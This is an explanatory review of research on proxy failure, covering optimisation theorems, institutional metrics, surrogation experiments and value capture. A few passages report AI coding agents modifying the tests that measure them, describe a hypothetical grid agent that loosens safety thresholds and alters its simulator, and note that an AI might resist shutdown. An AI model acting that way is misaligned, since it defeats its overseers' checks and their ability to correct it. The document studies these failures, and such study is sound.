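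In the example, Minimal Balance holds because the best state has a *y* of 3.32. Actual Balance holds for a world at (3, 3), since no state with *y* = 0 has a total above 4.25, but fails at (2, 2), where the total is only 4. So the two conditions, unlike compactness, distinguish between merely missing the best outcome and making things worse.

Actual Balance and Minimal Balance also require less of the utility function than compactness does. Rescaling utility can change compactness even when the order of states stays the same, as the version with a floor shows. Actual Balance depends only on that order, and Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best.

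Neth defends Actual Balance with the example of a university department that maximises its publication count. The department might do well to accept slightly less significant papers in return for more of them. But if its papers now have some significance, no number of wholly insignificant ones would make up for losing that significance. The condition comes close to assuming the theorem's conclusion, because in the theorem maximising the proxy already drives omitted features to their minimum, and Actual Balance adds that this is worse than the present. It is still useful, because people can ask whether a particular proxy omits something they now have and whose complete loss no gain elsewhere could compensate for.

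Neth defines ideal proxy loss as the highest feasible utility minus the utility of the state that maximises the proxy, which is about 2.4 in the example. Actual proxy loss is the utility of the present state minus the utility of the state that maximises the proxy. It is about 1.75 for a world at (3, 3) and −0.25 for one at (2, 2). Finding and maximising true utility instead of the proxy would be worthwhile even if the process itself reduced utility by up to 2.4. Unlike the balance conditions, these measures need a utility scale with meaningful differences.

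All these results describe the long run. They don't give the rate at which omitted features fall, and real optimisers may never get near the end. On the route in the table, the world was no worse off than at the start until the optimiser had made four fifths of the possible gain in *x*. Neth accepts this limitation but thinks it would be foolish to rely on it.

He also concludes that decision procedures that maximise a metric are often self-defeating in the long run, and he applies this to cost-benefit analysis and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. The conclusion follows only for people who keep the same metric and pursue it very hard. A ministry that uses cost-benefit analysis to choose between two bridges is far from the limit that the theorem describes.

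### What limits the divergence

Nobody in the model intervenes while the omitted features fall. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) compares cases from management, biology and neuroscience in which something often intervenes. The paper uses "proxy failure" in the broad sense, for any divergence between proxy and goal. In its opening example, which resembles the cobra story, French officials in Hanoi in 1902 paid residents for rat tails, and some residents bred rats for the reward.

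John and colleagues argue that a proxy comes under pressure to diverge from its goal when two conditions hold. Someone must reward or select on the basis of the proxy, and the system must be complex enough to offer ways of raising the proxy that don't serve the goal. They expect the pressure to grow with the stakes and the system's complexity, although they say the claim about complexity still needs rigorous testing.

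Pressure to maximise a proxy doesn't always lead to failure, partly because competition can limit the damage. Suppose a sales department rewards its staff for the number of telephone calls they make, and they keep calls too short to sell anything. Revenue falls, which gives managers a reason to change the measure, and if they don't, the firm may go bankrupt. John and colleagues think selection at the top of a hierarchy can restrain bad proxies at every level below in this way. Natural selection similarly limits the size of peacocks' tails, since a male whose tail is too cumbersome may not survive.

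Firms can also reduce the pressure themselves. In economists' models of pay, the easier it is for employees to distort a measure, the less an employer should tie pay to it. John and colleagues say this is why so many firms pay fixed wages. Some proxies are hard to fake because they are causally tied to the goal, and some stay informative even as they inflate. If every pupil's mark rises by ten points, the marks still rank the pupils correctly.

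But competition only preserves the qualities it selects for. Markets remove firms that lose money, which may include the least polluting ones, and profit is itself a proxy for what a society wants from its firms. Competition can even keep a poor proxy in place. Princeton University tried to stop grade inflation on its own, but gave up the policy after other universities didn't follow and students began to rank Princeton lower.

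In *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, a commentary on the article, Pernu (2024) objects that the article lacks a fully general account and that whether a proxy fails depends on how broadly one views the system. For example, a peacock's long tail may be a bad guide for a peahen whose goal is to have healthy sons, but a good one if her goal is to have many grandchildren, because her sons will inherit the tail and attract mates. John and colleagues themselves say that nobody can diagnose a failure without specifying the goal, which in biology the observer has to supply.

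Their two conditions also leave out how far the parties' interests conflict. Officials in Hanoi paid for tails because they wanted fewer rats, but the residents were after an income. If the residents had wanted fewer rats as much as the officials did, paying for tails might have worked well enough, even though cheating would have been just as easy.

### Limited capability and the Goldilocks result

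Researchers can observe the whole rise and fall more easily in machine learning than in institutions. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that true performance rose at first and then fell, much like the total in the table. Neth cites two later papers on preventing the fall. Coste and colleagues found in 2023 that using several reward models together reduces overoptimisation, and Karwowski and colleagues proposed in 2024 to stop training early. The problem has since appeared in AI agents that write software, some of which have modified the tests that measure their performance.

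Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how capable an optimiser can be before a crude proxy becomes dangerous. An untrained robot with random settings falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless but harmless. A superhumanly capable robot that maximises an arbitrary reward might rearrange the world into something people would hate. Marklund et al. count an outcome as catastrophic if its expected value is below a threshold set between the values of these two outcomes.

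One of their examples is a software agent that manages an electricity grid and is rewarded for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so a very capable agent loosens the safety thresholds and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Someone who foresaw this could forbid it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many such possibilities to list in advance.

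Marklund and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much information about the designer's wishes a proxy must contain if a fully capable agent is to stay above the threshold. The bound increases as good outcomes become rarer and as any particular outcome becomes harder to bring about. They conclude that the amount is prohibitive, but this depends heavily on the inputs. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 on a scale whose maximum is 1, arbitrary rewards yield about 0.01 (including their allowance for variation), and even the easiest outcome to bring about is attainable only one time in a million. The bound is then about 2.3 million bits, or under 300 kilobytes. The true requirement could be far higher, but a developer could easily meet this bound. Marklund and colleagues get prohibitive figures by supposing that it might take terabytes to specify a single outcome.

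Marklund and colleagues' "Goldilocks' Law" concerns weaker optimisers. The agent starts from a mix of the policies that do best on average when it knows nothing about its environment or the designer's wishes. It then shifts towards policies with higher proxy scores, but is penalised for moving away from the starting mix. Marklund and colleagues prove that if some of the starting policies may be better than others, then some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure will improve on the starting mix. This is true however little information the proxy contains, since even a little helps an agent that uses it only to choose among harmless policies.

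The penalty is again the KL divergence. Its weakness with heavy-tailed scores doesn't matter here, because the theorem assumes finitely many policies and outcomes and lets the designer pick a suitable proxy. Since the designer picks the proxy, the theorem doesn't show that one already in use is safe at low pressure. It also doesn't give the right level of pressure or the size of the gain, which could be tiny. Marklund and colleagues add that limiting an agent's capability also limits the good it can do.

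### Nearly perfect proxies

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows why designers who keep a powerful optimiser need more than a proxy that is accurate in nearly every state. Two trains approach a junction with two switches, which allow four settings. People value three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a crash, at 0. A proxy could match the first three values exactly but give the crash a 1. Maximising it would then crash the trains, even though it is wrong about only one setting. With twenty switches there are over a million settings, and an error about one of them could still cause a crash.

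Cross and colleagues prove a similar result for worlds whose states vary continuously. Designers might accept a proxy only if it stays within a small margin of people's true values in all but a tiny fraction of cases. However strict this test is, some proxy will pass it and still lead a sufficiently powerful optimiser to the worst possible state. They construct such a proxy by adding a very narrow spike to the true values at the worst state. This proves that such proxies exist, but not that training would produce one. They call their construction unnatural and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to serve people well.

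They also consider proxies that include every feature but weigh them wrongly. A state is efficient if no feature can increase without another decreasing. If the feasible states are bounded, maximising such a proxy can bring utility down to a given level exactly when some efficient state has utility that low. In the happiness and beauty example, (4.25, 0) is efficient, and maximising *x* + *y*/20 leads to it, so giving beauty a twentieth of its proper weight is as bad as leaving it out. But maximising *x* + *y*/2 leads to about (3.74, 2.74), with a total of 6.47, only 0.17 below the best possible, so a moderate error in the weights reduces utility only slightly here, even with unlimited optimisation.

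### Changing the proxy, or stopping in time

Neth considers whether people could do without a proxy by making their preferences coherent. Theorems in decision theory show that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms, such as preferring *a* to *c* if they prefer *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, acts as if maximising some utility function, even if they never write it down. He objects that the axioms don't restrict which outcomes have high utility. An AI system could satisfy every axiom and still kill everyone, and teaching it our preferences is no easier than building a good proxy.

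Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the proxy as conditions change. They define a feature's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the amount of the budget that the increase uses. At (4, 2) in the example, *y* is four times as sensitive as *x*, so moving a little of the budget from *x* to *y* adds about four times as much utility as it removes. Someone who was maximising *x* should now switch to *y*, and switch again before *y* gets too high. With more features, the proxy at each step should contain the most and the least sensitive ones, while the optimiser holds the others constant. They prove that this process converges on the best feasible state.

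Neth objects that this requires people to measure what they adopted a proxy to avoid measuring. Any feature might be needed in the proxy at some point, so they must be able to measure all of them. They also can't calculate sensitivities without knowing true utility, and the optimiser must hold constant features that perhaps nobody can observe. The proof also assumes compactness, an assumption Neth has already rejected. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves acknowledge that it is hard to stop a system from affecting a large and unknown set of features.

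They also show that the outcome depends heavily on how the optimiser behaves between revisions of the proxy. If it might destroy much of an omitted feature for a negligible gain in the proxy, the only safe policy is to switch it off at once. If it wastes nothing, people can guarantee improvement by always choosing the most sensitive features as the proxy, but only if the world changes slowly compared with how often they revise the proxy.

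When the optimisers are people, each change of proxy also gives them something new to exploit. John and colleagues describe a "proxy treadmill", in which agents find easy ways to raise a measure, the regulator raises the required level or adds new criteria, and the agents adapt again. One example is universities adding extracurricular activities to their admissions criteria because grades have inflated. Neth still thinks changing proxies can sometimes help. Using several at once can also help, but they may all omit the same thing.

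The remedy he finds most plausible, "chill optimisation", is more modest. People maximise the best proxy they have until things start getting worse, then look for a better one. They need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling. On the route in the table, they would stop soon after the total reached 6.58. The video service could do this by telephoning viewers after each change to its front page and reversing the changes they regretted.

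This doesn't guarantee an improvement, since things may get worse from the first step. It also depends on people noticing the decline promptly. If *x* had reached 4.17 before the effects appeared, the total would have fallen to 5.17, well below where it began. Neth adds that utility may fall for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster, so people could abandon a proxy that was doing good. Institutions may have legal reasons to keep using a failing measure, and an AI system might resist being switched off. He thinks the problem of AI resistance is probably easier to solve than designing the right proxy for every state of the world.

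## Experiments on people who are measured or scored

Neth's preferred remedy, maximising a proxy until things start getting worse, works only for people who can still tell the proxy from the goal. The staff of the video service have to notice that viewers' evenings are getting worse while minutes go up. If they have come to believe that more minutes are the same thing as better evenings, they will see no reason to stop. Management researchers have been testing for this mistake since 2012. Psychologists and economists have studied how payments and scores affect motivation, and those effects can look much like this mistake to an observer.

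Strategic Finance's *Let Me Explain!* gives the example of an IT help desk that judges technicians by how many tickets they close per shift. Some technicians pick the easy tickets and leave the hard ones in the queue, sometimes for weeks. A technician may do this because a better score brings her a bonus, because it has become a habit, or because she believes that good service means closing many tickets. The last of these is surrogation, and a technician who believes this would presumably change her mind if someone showed her the customers who are still waiting.

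She might also care about the count even though she knows those customers are suffering and she has nothing to gain from a high count. Only in that case would we say that her values had changed. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to remove the reward and see whether the behaviour continues. If it does, the experimenter has to point out the gap between the measure and the goal and check again.

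### Mistaking the measure for the strategy

Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) named surrogation in *Lost in Translation*. Firms translate their strategies into measures. For example, a company that wants satisfied customers might track survey scores. An experimenter can test for surrogation by, for example, asking people whether to adopt a change that would raise the scores without making customers more satisfied.

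Choi and colleagues based their predictions on attribute substitution, a theory by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick that people who face a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. For example, it is much easier to say which of two plans will raise the score than which will satisfy customers more. Choi and colleagues expected managers to make this substitution more often when their pay depended on a single measure of the strategy than when it depended on several. Two experiments supported this prediction. Using several measures probably reduces substitution because no single number can take the strategy's place.

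People who are paid on a measure have a reason to favour it whatever they believe. But in the experiments reported in *Surrogation*, a paper presented at a research seminar at Erasmus University, the mere presence of a measure was enough to make managers surrogate, even when it had no effect on their pay. Pay can't explain that result, but participants might still have reasoned that a firm wouldn't show them a number unless it wanted them to raise it. That would be a sensible guess about their employer's wishes rather than a confusion of the measure with the goal.

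The same paper supports the idea that surrogating takes less mental effort than keeping the measure and the strategy apart. Black, Kirwan and colleagues (2024), in *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, looked for signs of this effort in the brain. They scanned people reading phrases that described either measures or strategies. Brain regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones also responded more to the measures than to the strategies, and regions that respond more to abstract words showed the reverse. This suggests that a measure, such as a survey score, is easier to think about than a strategy, such as satisfying customers.

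Black and colleagues also found that greater brain activity and longer response times were associated with less surrogation. They take this to confirm that thinking harder can reduce surrogation. The association doesn't establish this, because people who took longer may have been more careful to begin with. If so, making a hasty manager slow down might achieve little.

### Chess players who bet for a boss

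The experiment that best separates surrogation from a response to incentives used chess. In *Decreasing Operational Distortion and Surrogation Through Narrative Reporting*, Bentley (2019) asked experienced players to bet on whether white or black would win unfinished games. They saw each board and its material count, which compares the pieces each side has left but ignores their positions. A chess engine's score also accounts for position, so it is a better guide to who is winning.

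Bentley could therefore compare games that were equally lopsided for different reasons. In one game, the engine score was 4.34 and the material count was 4, so the leading side was ahead on pieces. In another, the engine score was 4.36 but the material count was 0, so the advantage was entirely positional. Experienced players should bet about the same on both. Bentley measured bias as the average bet on games with a material advantage minus the average bet on games with a positional one. A player who bet an average of 8 on the first kind and 5 on the second would have a bias of 3.

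The players who acted as employees bet in three phases of ten boards each, first for themselves, then for a boss, and then for themselves again. The boss divided a bonus among four employees after seeing their bets and the material counts, but never saw the boards, the engine scores or the results. All the employees wrote a few sentences explaining each bet. One group knew that the boss would read these explanations, and the other knew that the boss would not.

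Employees whose boss couldn't read their explanations became more biased towards material once they were betting for the boss. They may simply have been responding to incentives, since a large bet on a side with no extra pieces would look foolish to someone who saw only the material count. But their bias did not return to its original level when they went back to betting for themselves, even though it was now in their interest to pick the likely winner. Employees whose boss read the explanations bet much as they had before, both during supervision and afterwards.

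In the third phase, players who kept favouring material hurt their own chances of winning, so they can't have been doing it for the bonus. Strategic Finance concludes that they had come to believe the material count reflected reality better than it does. Habit is another possible explanation, since they had just bet that way on ten boards. Cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs, might also have played a part, because a player who has been betting on material to please a boss may prefer to think those bets were good.

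None of these explanations involves a change of values. The players still wanted to win their bets but went about it less well. The experiment also doesn't show how long the effect lasts. Strategic Finance warns that the bias is very hard to remove once incentives are in place, but the experiment tracked it for only ten chessboards after the boss was gone.

### What reduces surrogation

Everyone in the chess experiment wrote explanations, so the players' protection must have come from knowing that the boss would read them. The boss couldn't check the explanations, but an employee could at least say that black's pieces were badly placed, and so did not have to choose between a good bet and one they could defend. Bentley found that players who had explained themselves to a boss were also more likely to write about the unmeasured aspects of the games when they later bet for themselves.

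Another remedy is to let managers choose the strategy. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013), in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, found that managers who did so surrogated less. To their surprise, deliberating about the strategy without choosing it did not have this effect. They conclude that involvement in the choice appears to be necessary and sufficient to mitigate surrogation. "Necessary" is too strong in general, because their own earlier experiments reduced surrogation by paying people on several measures. The findings support a narrower lesson, that a firm that consults its managers and then decides for them shouldn't expect much benefit.

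Thinking hard about the strategy did not reduce surrogation, which is some evidence against the theory that it comes from a lack of mental effort. Perhaps people need to think about how the measure relates to the strategy, and they can think about the strategy at length without doing that.

An experiment by Kelly Wang, Linda Chang and Mandy Cheng, *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023), fits this suggestion. They studied managers' investments in new products, varying whether the managers could modify their performance measures and how fast the business environment was changing. Flexible measures reduced surrogation when the environment was changing faster and when investing in one project meant giving up another. They illustrate this in UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making* with a carmaker that measures innovation by counting the new features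 in each model. If customers begin to care more about after-sales service, managers with a flexible system can add a measure of it.

Wang, Chang and Cheng think flexibility works because it prompts managers to ask whether their measures are still appropriate, which reminds them that a measure is different from a strategy. This would explain why the benefit appeared when conditions were changing, as managers in a stable market have less reason to ask. But managers who can change a measure can also make it easier to meet. In a real firm, where bonuses depend on the result, that could cancel out the gain.

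### When people are just following the money

Researchers sometimes report surrogation when a response to incentives would explain the behaviour equally well. Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, asked 80 online workers to imagine running a city's water treatment plant. They chose among nine ways of treating the water more cheaply. All nine kept the water within the acceptable range but reduced its quality to different degrees. Half the workers received a fixed payment worth $5, and the others received a bonus of 20% of whatever the plant saved.

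The average choice on the nine-point scale was 4.56 with fixed pay and 6.98 with the bonus, a difference of about one standard deviation. Akinyele counts this as more surrogation. But the bonus depended directly on the choice, so even people who understood the effect on the water would have earned more by picking a cheaper treatment. The result therefore doesn't show that they confused savings with good management. Akinyele also allows that managers may surrogate consciously because they care only about their metrics, and that definition includes ordinary self-interest.

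Akinyele also varied the city council's culture. Some participants read that the council was rigid and pursued savings regardless of a consultant's warnings, and others read that it was flexible and took warnings into account. The averages were 6.03 and 5.58, a difference that was not statistically significant. But with only 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of one point.

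Economists have a simpler explanation for behaviour like this, which is that people put their effort where the pay is. *Performance pay and multitasking in mission-oriented jobs* (Jones, Tonin and Vlassopoulos, 2018) tested this in a laboratory. When the work had no social mission, performance pay increased effort on the part of the job that earned money and reduced effort on the part that didn't. When it had one, performance pay made little difference to either. So a measure that distorts work in a sales office may distort it less in a hospital, at least while the staff still care about the hospital's mission.

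Very large rewards can also harm performance for reasons unrelated to beliefs about the measure. Collins's *Incentives in the workplace* describes an experiment that Ariely and colleagues published in 2009. They offered people in rural India bonuses worth about one day's, two weeks' or five months' pay for tasks requiring memory, concentration or creativity. People offered the largest bonus did worst on most tasks, apparently because they choked under pressure.

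Real scandals are even harder to interpret. Staff at the American bank Wells Fargo, which tracked the number of accounts per customer, opened 3.5 million accounts without authorisation. UNSW BusinessThink calls this a famous example of surrogation, while NC State's ERM Initiative, in *Preventing Metrics from Replacing Your Strategy*, notes that many people blame the bank's incentive scheme. An employee who opens an account without the customer's knowledge can hardly believe that the customer wanted it. Executives who saw only the rising total might have believed that customers wanted the accounts, so the scandal could involve both fraud by staff and surrogation by executives.

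### When a price replaces an obligation

In surrogation, people still want the goal but are confused about what counts as reaching it. A payment or penalty can also weaken the reasons people already had for doing something, such as interest or a sense of duty. Psychologists and economists call this effect motivation crowding out.

In the best-known field experiment, reported in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini observed ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. Parents sometimes collected their children late, so a teacher had to stay behind. At the start of the fifth week, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, for each child collected at least ten minutes late. The number of late parents rose over the following weeks until it had roughly doubled. Lateness stayed at the higher level after the centres dropped the fine in the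 seventeenth week.

Parents were late more often even though lateness had become more expensive, so this was not a simple response to incentives. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. Parents may not have known how the centre would react to repeated lateness, and learned from the fine that the worst consequence was a small charge. Or they may have thought of the teacher's extra time as a favour that they shouldn't abuse, until the fine made it a service they could buy. Under either explanation, parents changed their beliefs about the arrangement, but they may still have valued the teachers' time as much as before.

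The Haifa study covered only ten centres in one city, and charges often work as intended. When Ireland introduced a tax of 15 cents on plastic shopping bags in 2002, their use fell by about 90%. The Haifa result therefore shows only that a small charge can weaken an obligation, and that removing the charge may not restore it.

Laboratory studies of crowding-out usually pay some people for an interesting task, such as solving puzzles, and then watch what they do in an unpaid free period. Deci, Koestner and Ryan combined 128 such experiments in a 1999 meta-analysis. People whose reward had depended on completing the task spent about 0.36 standard deviations less of their free time on it than people who had not been rewarded. Praise increased that time by about 0.33 standard deviations. Cameron, Banko and Pierce objected in 2001 that only certain rewards do harm, and only for tasks people already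 enjoy, while rewards for dull tasks tend to increase interest.

Even where the effect is real, a free period of a few minutes measures only whether people feel like doing another puzzle that afternoon.

### Counting steps and pages

Measurement might crowd out motivation even without payment. Jordan Etkin tested this in *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification* (2016), a set of six experiments on activities people do for pleasure, such as colouring shapes, walking and reading. People who received a count of their output did more but enjoyed it less, and were less inclined to carry on afterwards. Etkin argues that a count draws attention to output, which makes a pleasant activity feel like work.

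This is almost the reverse of surrogation. A walker who had mistaken her step count for the pleasure of walking should report enjoying the walk more when the count was high. Etkin's participants did more but reported enjoying it less, so they could evidently tell the two apart. The experiments therefore show a change in motivation that participants could feel, but not that anyone came to value steps for their own sake.

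Ferguson and colleagues reviewed 39 systematic reviews of wearable activity trackers in 2022 and concluded that the devices add about 1,800 steps a day, with benefits lasting up to six months. Etkin's findings therefore don't mean that tracking is bad for people overall. If trackers make walking feel more like work, most people seem to keep walking anyway, and many bought the device for their health, not for fun. The evidence that trackers improve quality of life was much weaker. Whether tracking is worthwhile may therefore depend on whether someone walks for exercise or for enjoyment.

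### Likes as a score for what people post

Social media users also receive a running score, the likes and shares that other people give to some kinds of post more than others. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), William Brady, Killian McLoughlin, Tuan Doan and Molly Crockett asked whether this score teaches users to express more moral outrage. They used software to detect outrage in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. When users received more likes and shares than usual for outraged tweets, they were more likely to express outrage the next day. Outrage increased by only about 2 to 3% if the feedback doubled.

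Observational data can't rule out other causes, such as a news story that makes both a user and her followers angrier for several days. Brady and colleagues therefore also ran two experiments, with 240 participants in total, in which people choosing what to post on a simulated network chose outraged posts more often when those posts earned more likes. In the same year, Lindström and colleagues studied more than a million posts by over 4,000 people on several platforms and found that users timed their posts much as laboratory animals time their actions to get food. Their experiment with 176 people confirmed that likes affected how quickly people posted again. These results support the idea that likes act as rewards, but they concern how often people post, not how angry the posts are.

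Brady and colleagues found that users also adjusted to the norms of their networks. In ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was common, likes had less effect on whether a user expressed it. People there had probably learned from other people's posts how they were expected to write. So a user may post more outrage because it brings rewards, because it has become a habit, or because she now believes this is how people talk about politics.

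All three are changes in expression, and she could make them without feeling angrier or judging anyone by a new standard. A stronger test would follow what Bentley did with the boss and hide likes from some users for several months, then check whether their outrage returned to its earlier level and ask them in private what they thought of the people they had been denouncing.

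## Value capture: adopting a metric as one's own value

In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes people who let a number decide what is worth doing. The chess players who kept betting on material had not gone this far, because they still wanted to win their bets. A relative of Nguyen's planned a long holiday in Europe with two old friends, John and Shelley, and looked forward to museums, operas and long dinners. But John and Shelley wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. They turned down the opera because it involved too little walking, and cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached the day's target. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. The step count was clear, and they had no comparable number for an evening with a friend.

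### The three conditions

Nguyen defines value capture by three conditions. First, an agent has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Second, the agent is immersed in a larger setting, often an institution, that presents an explicit and usually simplified version of some value. Third, this version comes to dominate the agent's reasoning in the relevant part of life, without being modified.

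"Dominate" means that the outside value becomes the main source of reasons for action, so merely consulting a metric isn't capture. Nguyen imagines wanting to work for immigration reform and knowing that a degree from a prestigious law school would bring influence. He would look at the rankings, but might choose a lower-ranked school that taught activism better. Someone who pursues a step count for a few months, asks whether she feels better, and drops the target if she doesn't isn't captured either. Her step count is a controlled proxy, which its user checks against the goal and would revise or abandon if it served the goal badly.

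Value capture requires a person to adopt a value "unmodified", which excludes most of what people learn to value from each other. For example, a friend taught Nguyen what was thrilling about live jazz, but over the years he developed a taste that differed from hers.

Under Nguyen's definition, value capture can be voluntary. People often buy a Fitbit because they hope the step count will become their main motivation and get them walking. Nguyen considers this value capture if it works, because he objects to the values people end up with, even if they adopted them willingly.

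In value capture, a metric can replace a value that someone already had, or someone who hasn't yet worked out what she values can adopt the metric as a short cut. The second case is harder for an observer to detect because there is no earlier value to compare with the new one.

Nguyen also distinguishes wholesale capture from application capture. In wholesale capture, people change how they describe their values, as when someone who chose a career for joy comes to care only about the money. In application capture, they keep the old description but use the metric to decide what counts as fulfilling it. An academic may still sincerely say that she seeks truth and understanding, while judging each article by its citations and writing more like the highly cited ones. Application capture is close to surrogation, but wholesale capture differs because the person no longer has the old goal to confuse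 with the measure.

### Applicants, deans and governments

Nguyen's main case comes from *Engines of Anxiety*, a book by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder about American law schools. Before the magazine *US News & World Report* began to rank the schools, they pursued different missions, such as academic research, corporate law or service to poor local communities. Applicants had to think about which of these they wanted. The ranking depends mostly on new students' grades and test scores and on graduates' employment. A school that put its effort into a local community therefore fell in the ranking, and its donations and applications promptly fell too. Espeland and Sauder report that most schools gave up their distinctive missions. In *A Philosopher’s Case for Living Playfully Without Keeping Score*, Rothfeld (2026) repeats an example from Nguyen's later book, in which some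 schools even encouraged unlikely applicants so that they could reject more people and improve their score.

The deans who did this may not have been captured, since, as Nguyen says, they had to chase the ranking even if their own values stayed the same. His example of capture is the applicants. Some cared about rank only because employers did, but Espeland and Sauder, who studied online discussions among applicants, report that most seemed to care about rank directly and assumed that the aim was to get into the "best" school on the list.

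This evidence is stronger on what the schools did than on what the applicants valued. An applicant who writes that she must get into a top-ten school may mean that the firms she wants to join recruit there, and she may never have separated wanting the school from wanting the job. To settle the matter, we would need to know whether she would still want the top-ten school if employers stopped caring about rank.

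The Human Development Index seems to avoid this difficulty. The United Nations publishes it to rank countries by how well they support quality of life. Nguyen cites the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, who says that the committee behind the index published a long report with it and warned that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and became very keen to move up the ranking, although no concrete reward depended on it. Nguyen concludes that value capture can happen to groups as well as individuals.

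But a government can gain from a higher rank even if nobody pays the government for achieving it. A minister can use it to impress voters or foreign investors, or may want to avoid the embarrassment of falling behind a neighbouring country. If so, the government was still treating the ranking as a means to something else.

### Why an unadjusted value may fit badly

Nguyen argues that value capture is harmful because a captured person's values are likely to fit her badly. Their coming from outside can't be enough to make capture harmful, since people get most of their values from parents, teachers and friends. He relies on the philosopher Elijah Millgram's account of "practical induction", in which people try out a specific goal, live with it for a while, and then adjust it based on how they feel. Interest and happiness are evidence that the goal suits them, while boredom or listlessness is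 evidence that it doesn't.

When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried, like most beginners, to move up the standard scale of difficulty. Once he stopped improving, his climbing days filled with dread. He switched to looking for interesting routes and climbing them as delicately as he could, and came home from trips feeling restored. Another climber might have flourished by pursuing harder climbs on the standard scale.

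Institutions can't let each person adjust a metric in this way. Nguyen draws on the historian Theodore Porter, who argues that large organisations prefer numbers because people with little shared background can understand them and add them up. To make a number portable, its designers have to remove whatever depends on local context. In England, for example, people once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil. A king who gave each of his soldiers a hide would have treated them more equally than one who gave each of them ten acres. But only local people could say how much land made a hide, so distant officials needed acres. A teacher can likewise tailor written comments to a future nurse or a future journalist, but an admissions officer can't average those comments across thousands of applicants.

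People do better with values they have adjusted to their own experience, but an institution's metric has to stay the same for everyone. Someone who adopts the metric unchanged will therefore probably live by a value that suits her less well than one she could have adjusted herself. Nguyen compares this to agreeing to a software licence, which the user can accept or refuse but can't change. On this argument, the problem can arise even if the institution means no harm, and a better metric wouldn't remove it, because that metric would have to be just as rigid.

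Nguyen's career illustrates the argument. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy*, he says he entered philosophy for its big questions, became obsessed with journal and department rankings in graduate school, and wrote philosophy that bored him. That boredom is the kind of feedback Millgram describes.

Capture delayed his adjustment to the feedback but did not prevent it. According to 99% Invisible's *The Score*, a podcast episode about his later book, he nearly left the profession after ten years in it, then set the rankings aside and followed his curiosity.

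Nguyen presents value capture as a loss that is sometimes worth accepting. The size of the loss depends on what a person would have done otherwise, so someone who would never have examined her values loses little by taking them from a fitness tracker. It also depends on how much people differ. What makes exercise worthwhile varies a great deal from person to person, while a campaign to raise vaccination rates needs a target that everyone shares.

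Values can also lose detail when nobody imposes them from outside. Nguyen describes, in slightly fictionalised form, how humanities staff at his university agreed to defend their departments by asking for 5% more posts and a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour in the faculty. Nguyen would have liked to push for creative work too, but a changing series of representatives could not have tracked that over the years. He uses the term "value swamping" for cases where a group's shared targets come to dominate its members' own reasoning. The members helped to write these targets, so the loss of detail comes from the size of the group.

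### Why the argument does not rest on autonomy

Nguyen (2021), in a talk also called *Value Capture*, said that by internalising metrics "we damage our own autonomy". In the 2024 paper, he says he gave up this version of his objection to value capture after reading work on relational autonomy, especially by feminist critics of idealised pictures of the independent person. Even the most autonomous people get many of their values from others, so a definition of autonomy that ruled out capture might also rule out ordinary upbringing. People also choose capture to help them do what they have decided to do, such as exercise, which looks like a gain in autonomy.

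Nguyen says he is undecided about the autonomy argument, and in another footnote in the same paper he still claims that devices like the Fitbit undermine the process by which people deliberate. But his main argument treats control over one's values as useful because it leads to better-fitting values. This lets him criticise capture that people freely chose, but the criticism then depends on how their lives go. He therefore has little to say against the capture of someone who is thriving and would not have done better with a value of her own.

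### What *The Score* adds

In *The Score* (2026), Nguyen asks why scoring systems are enjoyable in games and deadening in institutions. In an interview with Mounk, *C. Thi Nguyen on Why Measuring Everything Ruins Everything*, he says he long blamed the fact that institutions write down exactly what counts. After about a year he realised that games do this too, and that it is why players become absorbed in them so easily. He now thinks the difference is that players can change the rules or switch to another game, and nobody needs to compare their scores with those of strangers. Institutions need such comparisons, so they can't let people alter the metric. On this account, a precise goal can be harmless as long as people are free to change it.

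The book adds to the 2024 paper's explanation of why people let metrics take over. The paper suggested that people trust numbers partly because they are easy to take in, and that a simple goal is pleasant to pursue and easy to justify to others. In *Objectivity Laundering*, an excerpt from the book, Nguyen adds that metrics can hide the fact that anyone made a choice. A 1948 cost-benefit analysis for the US National Park Service valued a visitor's day in a park at 12.5 cents. Everything calculated from that figure looked objective, but someone had simply decided what a day was worth.

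In other cases the measurement is sound. A student told Nguyen that weight loss is an objective measure of fitness and health. The decision to use weight as a measure of health isn't objective, even though weight is. Following the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, Nguyen argues that what counts as a healthy knee depends partly on the person's interests. An Olympic sprinter may accept pain in old age for a chance at a medal, while someone else wants above all to walk without pain for as long as possible.

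In the book, Nguyen calls value capture "the new bad faith", after the existentialists' term for pretending to oneself that one has no choice. The term fits the student better than it fits someone who buys a Fitbit hoping to have her values captured, because the Fitbit buyer knows she is making a choice. It also brings the book closer to the complaint about autonomy that the paper had set aside.

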